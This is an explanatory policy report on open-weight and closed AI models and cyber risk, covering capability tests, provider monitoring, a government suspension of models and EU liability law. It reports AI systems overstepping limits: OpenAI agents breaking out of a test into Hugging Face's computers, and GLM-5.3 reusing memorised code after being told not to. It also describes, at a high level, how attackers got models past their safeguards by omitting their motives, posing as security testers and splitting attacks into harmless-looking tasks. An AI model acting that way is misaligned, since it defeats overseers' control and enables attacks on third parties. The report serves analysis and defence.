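AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 before its weights were due to be released. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, a week after Moonshot released the model as a hosted service.

On the same simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of their ten.

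Kimi K3's limits were clearer on ExploitBench. It never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it for 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average.

UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. The simulation is easier to attack than a real network because nobody is defending it, setting off an alarm has no consequences, and its designers made sure that the attack can be completed.

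A success rate of one in ten may still be enough for a criminal. Suppose each attempt costs $50:

average cost of one success = $50 ÷ 0.1 = $500

That is little money for work that would take an expert about 20 hours. But on a real network, the nine failures could also alert the defenders.

### The two-week delay for GLM-5.3

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. Part of the training rewarded the model for finding security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that its skill at building exploits rose well beyond what the company had intended. If fine-tuning was enough to double the score, other organisations with the weights, suitable practice tasks and enough computing power might achieve something similar, and testing the published version cannot rule this out.

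When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, it held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. In the meantime only selected security partners could use the full model. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) names two universities and several Chinese security companies that had worked with Z.ai on testing. (Zhipu is Z.ai's Chinese name.)

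Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models found in 269 software projects. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company rated more than 1,000 of them critical or high. The other article puts a similar number in the medium-to-high range, which would make the list less alarming.

The weights of GLM-5.3 were released on August 28. According to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model does not have the permissive MIT licence of GLM-5.2, and running it takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory. Ordinary laptops can't run it, but an organised criminal group could get the necessary hardware.

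Z.ai's two-week delay was long enough to find flaws, but two weeks is rarely long enough to get every user to install the fixes. The lag between closed and open-weight models gave defenders far more time. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview in April, almost five months before the weights of GLM-5.3 became public, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using the models that are best at building exploits. Z.ai's restrictions ended when it published the weights, and the company acknowledged that it could not control what people did with them afterwards.

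Z.ai has commercial reasons both to advertise GLM-5.3's hacking ability and to present the release as responsible. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its market value rose from $7 billion to about $65 billion by mid-July, according to NIST. The American researcher Nathan Lambert writes in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (Lambert, 2026) that Chinese developers take every chance for an easy marketing win against their American rivals.

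### Safeguards that depend on the wording

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show that a model-level safeguard can easily miss harmful work, and an attacker may only need to leave out the motive to get past it. In the first test, CAISI gave the model 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. In the second test, CAISI asked it to build exploits for ten ExploitBench vulnerabilities without stating any malicious purpose, and it never refused.

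Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the joint tests either. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's narrow tasks, but complied when asked again a few times. GLM-5.2 was more cautious with sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models, but answered them far more often than the American models did. That test did not measure whether the answers were correct.

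Z.ai said it had added protections against malicious requests to GLM-5.3, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. These protections appear to have had little effect. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular gave the published model 13 attack scenarios and it refused none.

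*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. If Claude's safeguards included filters, the tests compared GLM-5.3 on its own with a finished product.

Open weights explain only part of this weakness. The unmodified versions of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 complied with requests for help because of how Z.ai and Moonshot trained them. gpt-oss, which also has open weights, resisted a common jailbreak much better than DeepSeek's models did. Stronger refusals would at least stop people who lack the skill to fine-tune a model.

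They could also hinder defenders, who need to ask many of the same questions as attackers. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the computers of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to investigate, but Axios reports that the safeguards of leading American models blocked the work, so the company used GLM-5.2.

### Was Anthropic right about GLM-5.3?

In its study published on September 29, Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits by itself, and that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards had significantly increased the hacking ability available to criminals. Anthropic also acknowledged that defenders could benefit.

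GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Chance could easily explain a difference this small. On this test, an open-weight model had caught up with Mythos Preview in less than five months, faster than Epoch AI's broader index suggests.

Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in showing that an open-weight competitor is dangerous. It was also preparing to go public at the height of the dispute. The chip maker Nvidia has the opposite interest, because many of those who run open models need its chips. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, wants American companies to release more open models.

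Testers with no such stake support Anthropic's assessment of the model's ability, though not every detail. Fasano and colleagues note that on September 17 CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Irregular found that it completed three of its 13 scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. In those scenarios it moved between machines, repaired its own tools and extracted the target data. It never completed the other ten, and a model that can write an exploit can't necessarily carry out a whole attack.

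Irregular also found that memorised code may inflate the scores. In a separate test, researchers planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which could help it spot what had changed. A model can't do this with a company's private software. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so the problem affects scores for both open-weight and closed models.

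GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code after the researchers told it not to. Irregular advises organisations to check how reliably the model obeys restrictions before giving it more access.

### How much harm has anyone traced to these models?

Lambert, who builds open models, answered Anthropic on October 6. By then the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month, and nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert argued that even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April, the result would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

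Later that month, researchers disclosed an unusual number of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, including the code-hosting system GitLab. Some people called the month "Black October". The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), published on October 30, Lambert largely stood by the earlier argument but admitted being nervous about it. Lambert also conceded that "fine" may be the wrong word for a period in which the software industry has to change how it works at great expense.

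Black October is weak evidence about open-weight models in particular. A disclosure means that somebody found a flaw, often to get it fixed, but that person may have used a closed model or no model at all. Mowshowitz (2026), who is generally more worried than Lambert, wrote in *AI #192* on October 29 that security testers were behind most of the important hacks so far, so there had been no major damage. Mowshowitz expects this luck to run out.

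The attack on Taiwan's government is a more direct example of harm, although few details are available. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack. Axios does not name the model behind the agents, which could be closed even if the agents' software is open source. The attack also happened before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, so that release can't have caused it.

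In a demonstration, Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to create a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. Lambert points out that a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page, and that finding an exploit is only one of several steps in an attack.

The lack of attacks attributed to these models is evidence against predictions of immediate catastrophe. It is weaker evidence of how often criminals use them, because developers have no record of how their models are used on private servers. Investigators have to rely on traces on the victim's computers, which may not show which model wrote the code. Serious attacks can also take months to prepare or discover.

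### Who can see the attacker?

Joshua Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* centres on the absence of such records. A criminal who uses a closed model has to keep opening fake accounts and find prompts that get around the model's refusals. Even if that works, the provider keeps a log, and if it later discovers the account, it can learn the attacker's methods, goals and targets, and warn the victims. Saxe thinks this risk discouraged many attackers from using AI agents.

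GLM-5.2 removed the risk for anyone who can run it privately. Saxe estimates that eight high-end graphics chips are enough to run it and that training it to accept any request should be trivial. People who can't afford the chips may be able to rent access from criminals who can, much as they already buy malware and stolen passwords. Saxe expects the models to help with several parts of a crime, from writing malware to keeping up a long correspondence with a romance scam victim.

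The argument depends on how well providers detect abuse, and criminals have also misused closed models such as Claude. Someone who rents GLM-5.2 from an ordinary hosting company may also leave a log there. Visibility drops most when attackers run the model on hardware they control.

One of the main replies to fears about open-weight models used to be that the most capable ones would cost too much for most attackers to run. In April, Lambert guessed in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that a model like Mythos might need about 100 graphics chips, at around $10,000 a day, which would keep it away from most attackers. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, less than a tenth of the size Lambert assumed, and roughly matched Mythos Preview on Anthropic's exploit test. The cost barrier is therefore lower than he estimated.

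The other reply is that defenders can use the same tools. Lambert argues that companies could fine-tune open-weight models to secure their own systems, and that the world shouldn't depend on one private company to judge the safety of essential software. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes GLM-5.3 as a cheaper way for companies to look for hidden bugs. Hugging Face's investigation shows that defenders do benefit from these tools.

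Saxe agrees with much of this. He calls GLM-5.2 an emergency, but proposes giving defenders wider access to AI, including the strongest closed models, even if attackers sometimes get access too. The disagreement is mostly about speed. An attacker needs one working exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, test it and install it everywhere. AI speeds up finding flaws and writing fixes more than installing them, which may have to wait until a hospital can switch off a scanner.

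### What banks, hospitals and software maintainers can do

A bank gains little protection from criminals by refusing to use open-weight models, since the criminals can download them anyway. It can, however, reduce its own systems' exposure to attack. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as a short period in which defenders can prepare for abilities that will later be available without the same safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to strengthen their basic protections and use AI in defence.

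Installing fixes quickly has become more important. ExploitBench gives a model the vulnerable software and the patch, which is roughly what an attacker has once a vendor publishes a fix. GLM-5.3's score suggests that a published patch can help criminals attack organisations that have not installed it yet. A bank that installs updates once a quarter can leave them up to three months to do so.

Hospitals with small security teams resemble the weakly defended networks that Kimi K3 sometimes overcame. The simulated attack begins with the intruder already inside the network. A hospital can make the later steps harder by limiting what an intruder can reach with one stolen password and by having someone respond to alarms. The simulation had neither defence, so its results don't show how far Kimi K3 would get against them.

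Hospitals and banks can also prepare a local model for investigating a breach, in case a closed one refuses to help. However, eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that organisations that run the model themselves must handle access control, logging and monitoring. Given Irregular's results, an investigator should start by giving GLM-5.3 copies of files to read and no permission to change live systems.

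Software maintainers, many of them volunteers, may be affected first. Z.ai offers to scan open-source projects with a GLM model, which could find serious flaws before criminals do but could also produce more reports than a small team can check. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites the paper behind CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities on which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%. In that paper, people checked 759 crashes and confirmed only nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. Maintainers who accept such scans should ask for a way to reproduce each flaw and, where possible, a proposed fix.

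## Claude: a provider that can stop abusers and can cut off customers

Anthropic can see how customers use Claude and can close their accounts, whereas criminals who run GLM-5.3 on their own hardware leave no record with its developer. This control has helped Anthropic stop attacks, though often only after the attackers had stolen data. In June 2026 it also let the American government take two new Claude models away from every customer in one evening.

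### The Claude Code campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attacks, says only that a link to China is likely.

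The attackers persuaded Claude to help by posing as employees of security firms testing a client's defences. They also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing an exploit. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work.

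The sustained activity eventually set off Anthropic's monitoring. Over the next ten days the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The bans could not undo what the attackers had already done. They had broken into a handful of the targets, copied data, collected passwords and created an account that would let them back into a victim's database. They also seem to have passed some of their access to other teams.

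The confirmed victims included technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic does not say whether the attackers got into any financial institution. It also doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long it ran before Anthropic's monitoring detected it.

Claude's errors slowed the attackers. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

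### What bans achieved in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic selected the most notable cases, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like. In several of them, a ban had only a limited effect. (An API key is a password that lets software use a paid service.)

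| Who used Claude | What they did | What limited the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Took millions of payment card records from one technology provider | They could use API keys stolen from their victims |
| A French-speaking political activist | Got into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations | The activist had worked for a month on stolen keys |
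| The operator of an AI platform for life scientists in countries Anthropic does not serve | Gave the scientists covert access to Claude, including for virus research | The operator regained access within days |
| A probable consultant to Mali's intelligence service | Designed a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | The finished system runs on local models |

One ShinyHunters affiliate took about three hours to go from a single stolen developer token, which works like a password, to full control of a victim's cloud systems. An investigation that takes days can't prevent such a theft, though it may prevent the next one. Attackers used one stolen API key for roughly three weeks. Stolen keys make abuse harder to spot because the requests appear to come from a legitimate customer.

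A Chinese-speaking espionage group targeted about 50 organisations, including some in healthcare and finance. Anthropic's report describes break-ins at an education company, a retailer and a government agency, so it does not show that the group got into a hospital or bank. In another case, a Russian-speaking criminal who had earlier attacked financial technology companies attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. One goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, which the attacker never got.

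In 2026, attackers still benefited from splitting their work into innocent-looking pieces. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group, but its safeguards were less consistent when the group spread the work over smaller sessions. CAISI had found a similar weakness in the open-weight model GLM-5.2. With Claude, however, Anthropic could later connect the sessions and ban the accounts.

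Some abusers also combined several models. The life science platform sent a competitor's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse. Banning such abusers may only move part of their work elsewhere.

Outsiders cannot check most of these cases because Anthropic usually withholds the victims' names and the main evidence is in its own logs. Among the exceptions, Microsoft separately described the method one group used to attack hotel guests over Wi-Fi, and the investigative group All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the tip that exposed a Russian propaganda operation. Anthropic benefits commercially from showing that monitoring works. Its admissions that banned users returned, or had already taken data, are more believable because they don't serve that interest.

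The report also does not show what share of abuse Anthropic catches, which would require an estimate of the abuse it misses. A rise in reported cases could mean more abuse, better detection or more customers.

### Monitoring requires access to customers' data

A provider can investigate abuse only if it can examine what customers send. Some customers pay for "zero data retention", which means the provider does not store their requests. The life science platform used such a service to hide what its users requested.

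For Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get past the safeguards. GitHub (2026) noted that the other Claude models in its programming assistant, Copilot, had no such requirement. A hospital that wanted the newest model would therefore have had to let Anthropic hold its requests, including any patient notes in them, for 30 days.

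A provider may learn a lot this way. According to the September report, Anthropic came across internal company documents and working passwords while investigating other AI companies. Monitoring can protect the public from a dangerous customer, but it exposes every other customer's data to the provider's staff or to anyone who breaks into its systems. Hospitals that run a model locally avoid this exposure, but no provider then monitors the model for dangerous use.

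### How the government suspended two models

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a government order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on June 12, three days after the release. The order required the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check every user's nationality at once, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept working. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed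 the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested other models, several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the open-weight Kimi family, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

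If this is right, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from attackers. The government could make Anthropic switch off its models, but neither the government nor Moonshot could recall copies of Kimi that people had already downloaded. But Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, and matching a few simple results does not show that Kimi K2.7 was as dangerous as Fable 5 would be without its safeguards.

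Amazon's role was unusual because it is also one of Anthropic's largest investors. It has invested about $8 billion and committed up to $25 billion more (Fortune, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He told a congressional hearing that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

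### The legal basis

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private notice, called an "is informed" letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic would have needed a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere in the world access to the two models.

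The department regularly sends such letters to companies that sell chips or chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because earlier letters concerned particular buyers.

The government did not publish the letter, so outside lawyers had to infer its exact basis. Just Security pointed to the department's power over activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, a bipartisan group of four members of Congress (2026) understood that the department had relied on a rule about military intelligence. They asked what facts supported such a finding, whether the department had followed the public process the law requires for new controls on emerging technologies, and whether unrestricted open-weight models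 had the same ability.

Kessler later said that an "is informed" letter, unlike a licence application, does not require review by other departments. This let the control take effect quickly, which would be useful if a model posed an immediate danger. It also meant that the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to agree before customers lost access, and customers had no chance to object.

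Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants a transparent process set out in law. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had named the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Just Security mentions speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, but no published evidence settles whether that was true.

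### Who lost service

Every user of the two models lost access, whether through Anthropic's own products or another company's. Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot the same day.

The suspension most clearly hurt software and security companies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across both industries. Companies with access to Mythos 5 had been using it to look for software flaws, so the order interrupted some defensive work. Most programmers could easily switch, because Claude Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models remained available in Copilot.

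There is little evidence from finance. The State of AI's *First Goldman, Now JPMorgan Blocks Claude for Its Hong Kong Staff* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report from June 18 that JPMorgan had removed Claude from the list of models its Hong Kong employees could use. Reuters could not verify the report. The American order covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it does not explain why a bank would remove Claude altogether. Still, the case shows that a bank's employees in one territory can lose a model while their colleagues elsewhere keep it.

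No hospital appears to have reported that the suspension disrupted patient care. The timing probably helped, since few hospitals would have adopted a model for clinical work within three days of its release. The harm could have been much greater if the order had covered a model that hospitals and banks had been using for a year.

### A partial return, then a changed model

Access came back in stages. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. Anthropic said that customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services would get it back as quickly as possible, but gave no date.

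Foreign organisations therefore waited longer than the first American ones. On June 27, an approved American company had access to Mythos 5, but a German hospital that needed it to check its systems would not have had access, however responsible it was.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work with government testers, and quick reports of serious jailbreaks. The process for sharing models before release is voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it, which puts pressure on them to take part.

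Fable 5 came back with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When the filter blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. A software team that tested Fable 5 on June 10 would have needed to test it again in July, because some of the team's requests might now go to a weaker model.

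### What central control allows

In each of these events, the provider could act on every copy of the model its customers used. This lets it protect people, but also disrupt their work.

| Provider's action | Example | With a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ban a user | The Claude Code campaign | The developer cannot do this |
| Repair a safeguard | Fable 5's new filter | Each user must install the repair |
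| Change the model behind a name | GPT-4's shifting answers in 2023 | Only the holder can change it |
| Retire a model | Copilot's September 2026 retirements | The copy keeps working |
| Cut off all customers | The June 2026 suspension | The copy keeps working, but updates may stop |

Model retirement is the most routine way customers lose access. On July 31, 2026, GitHub (2026) listed six models that it would remove from Copilot on September 1, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Customers had about a month to move to newer models. Individual customers on annual plans could keep Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a model's retirement date could depend on the customer's plan.

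Santos de Moura and colleagues tested code written by Gemini 3.1 Pro and other models for security flaws. A team that had adapted its reviews to those results would have had to start again with the replacement. GitHub's decision did not necessarily end access through Google, but a customer may depend on a reseller's schedule as well as the developer's.

Unannounced changes are harder to plan for because the customer may not notice them. In its September report, Anthropic alleges two extreme cases, both involving developers of open-weight models. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests for its Kimi models to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers to customers as Kimi's. DeepSeek allegedly did something similar with selected users of certain programming tools. Anthropic alleges that both companies also used Claude's answers to train their own models.

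Anthropic competes with both companies, and outsiders can't inspect the traffic it describes. If the allegation is true, a bank that chose Kimi through Moonshot's service to avoid an American provider might have sent its data to one anyway. The bank's tests of "Kimi" might also have measured Claude. The bank would have prevented both problems by running the downloaded weights on its own server.

### Dependence on a few providers

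Financial supervisors worry about such dependence because one failure can hit many institutions at once. In *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates supervisors internationally, listed reliance on a few suppliers among the main risks. It also warned that institutions using the same models and data might behave alike. If ten banks use the same model to judge loans and it is wrong about a certain kind of borrower, all ten may make the same mistake.

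The Bank of England raised both concerns in a 2025 paper on AI in the financial system. In a 2024 survey it ran with Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the three outside model suppliers that firms named most often accounted for 44% of all mentions of model suppliers, up from 18% in 2022. Because the survey counted mentions, it does not measure how much work firms gave each supplier.

A much higher figure circulates for the United States. A World Economic Forum article by an employee of an open-weight developer gives three providers 88% of business use. The number matches estimates by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*:

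share of the top three = Anthropic 40% + OpenAI 27% + Google 21% = 88%

Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it gains if Anthropic looks like the market leader. The article's author has a different interest, since a picture of heavy dependence helps sell open-weight models. The estimate measures companies' API spending on models, which understates the importance of cheap ones. By contrast, open-weight models dominate OpenRouter's ranking, which is based on use. Neither figure shows how many banks or hospitals would struggle if one provider disappeared.

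The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, turns this concern into legal duties for financial firms. Banks and insurers must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Before signing a contract for an important function, they must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace. They also need a tested plan for leaving any supplier that supports an important function. These duties would normally cover a hosted language model that a bank uses for such a function, such as credit decisions.

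European authorities can also supervise the most important suppliers directly. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None of the 19 was mainly a developer of language models, although banks can use several language models through those clouds. DORA does not cover hospitals.

Exit plans often assume that a bank has months to move. The June order took effect the same evening, so a bank would also have needed a plan for the next morning.

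### Would a downloaded fallback help?

An organisation could keep an open-weight model on its own server in case a closed one becomes unavailable. No provider could switch that copy off, and it would keep working if the provider went bankrupt or left the country. Fortune suggested that the June order might drive foreign customers towards models from their own countries, but saw no real European alternative. European customers can also download an open-weight model from another country.

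A second hosted model is usually enough for short interruptions. On July 16, 2026, Fable 5 had problems in Copilot for about four and a half hours. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) attributes the problems to a supplier and reports an average error rate of 1.4%, with a peak of 30.85%. Users could avoid the errors by choosing another model.

Suppose two services are each unavailable 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons:

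time when both are unavailable = 1% × 1% = 0.01%

That is less than an hour a year, compared with more than three days for one service alone. The benefit shrinks if both services run in the same company's data centres, or if one government order covers both. A local model protects against more of these shared failures, but it still needs electricity, working hardware and someone who knows how to run it.

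Hardware is the most visible cost. Suppose a hospital paid the $280,000 a year that Lv and colleagues estimated for the full DeepSeek R1, but used it for only 19 days, the length of the Fable 5 suspension:

cost per day of use = $280,000 ÷ 19 ≈ $14,700

A smaller model would cost less but do worse. Renting chips only when needed would also save money, but many other customers might try to rent them on the same day.

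The organisation also needs staff who can maintain the system and respond when it fails at night. A large bank may already employ such staff, but a small clinic probably does not. If the clinic hires a contractor to run the fallback, it depends on the contractor instead.

Testing may be the hardest part to postpone, because a fallback that nobody has checked could replace an interruption with wrong answers. The bank cannot rely on its test results from the closed model, even if it uses the same prompts, because an instruction that reduces bias in one model may increase it in another. It would need to repeat its tests for accuracy, bias and false reasons on the fallback. If the model acts as an agent, the bank would also need to test whether an attacker can hijack it.

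The fallback does not need to match the closed model at every task. A hospital might use it to search old records and let doctors write their own summaries until the usual service returns. For triage, relying on nurses' judgement may be safer than switching to a weaker model, provided the nurses have kept in practice. Software teams have the least to lose from a short interruption, because they can usually delay a task or choose another hosted model.

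A downloaded model makes most sense as a fallback if the organisation also uses it for ordinary work. A hospital could process its most sensitive notes locally every day and send less sensitive tasks to a closed model. This would spread the cost of the hardware and keep staff familiar with the system. The hospital could then stop using the closed model for one planned morning to find out which tasks the local one cannot take over.

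## European law: who answers for harm from an open or closed model

A company that controls a model can stop abuse, but it may also be held responsible for harm the model causes. Two laws matter most in the European Union. The AI Act sets duties for companies that develop or use AI, which public authorities enforce with fines. The new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation from a product's manufacturer. Both laws have looser rules for some freely released software, but under different conditions, so a developer may be exempt from a duty under one law and still be liable under the other.

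Many of the rules do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk uses.

| Date | Rules that begin to apply |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce those duties |
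| December 9, 2026 | Product Liability Directive, for products placed on the market after this date |
| August 2, 2027 | Developers' duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so it has until August 2027 to meet the duties for that model. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after the duties took effect, so they applied to that model from the start.

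### What the developer of a model owes

A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a language model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Training a model with one billion weights on a large dataset takes roughly that many, so most models that a hospital could run on a single graphics chip qualify.

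The provider's duties depend on the model's licence and on whether the model has "systemic risk", meaning it is among the most capable models and could cause widespread harm.

| Provider's duty | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for the authorities | Exempt | Applies |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
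| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Applies | Applies |
| Test for systemic risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, secure the model | Does not apply | Applies |

Developers of closed models without systemic risk have the first five duties. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines that a developer who publishes a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use has already provided much of the transparency that the first three duties are meant to ensure. But weights reveal little about the training data, so the copyright policy and the summary are still compulsory.

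The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A common way to estimate the figure is to multiply the weights that the model uses for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. DeepSeek made R1 from its V3 model, which uses 37 billion weights at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, according to DeepSeek's technical report on V3:

training compute ≈ 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

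This is about a third of the threshold. R1's extra training added compute, but probably not enough to reach the threshold. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest Llama 3.1 model, well above the threshold, so publishing the weights does not exempt that model.

The exemption rewards developers for transparency, but it does not cover models with systemic risk because transparency does not make a dangerous ability safer. If a published model is good at hacking, outsiders can study that skill, but criminals can also use it. The developer of a model above the threshold may argue that it is not among the most capable, but cannot avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards. This is sensible for open-weight models because users can remove their safeguards.

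Training compute is only a rough guide to danger. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year.

### Which licences qualify for the exemption

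To qualify, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model for free. The Commission's guidelines rule out licences that allow only research, forbid redistribution, or require users above a certain size to sign a separate agreement. DeepSeek's MIT licence meets these conditions. The Kimi K3 licence probably does not, because larger companies that sell access to the model must sign a separate agreement. Moonshot would then have to meet the full set of duties for Kimi K3 even if the model posed no systemic risk.

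Developers may forbid uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and do not single out particular groups. They can also sell optional support or premium versions without losing the exemption, but they cannot make users pay for access or watch advertisements on the only website that offers the model. If downloading the model requires personal data, the developer may use the data only for security.

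The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that disagrees with them may have to go to court.

### When fine-tuning makes someone a provider

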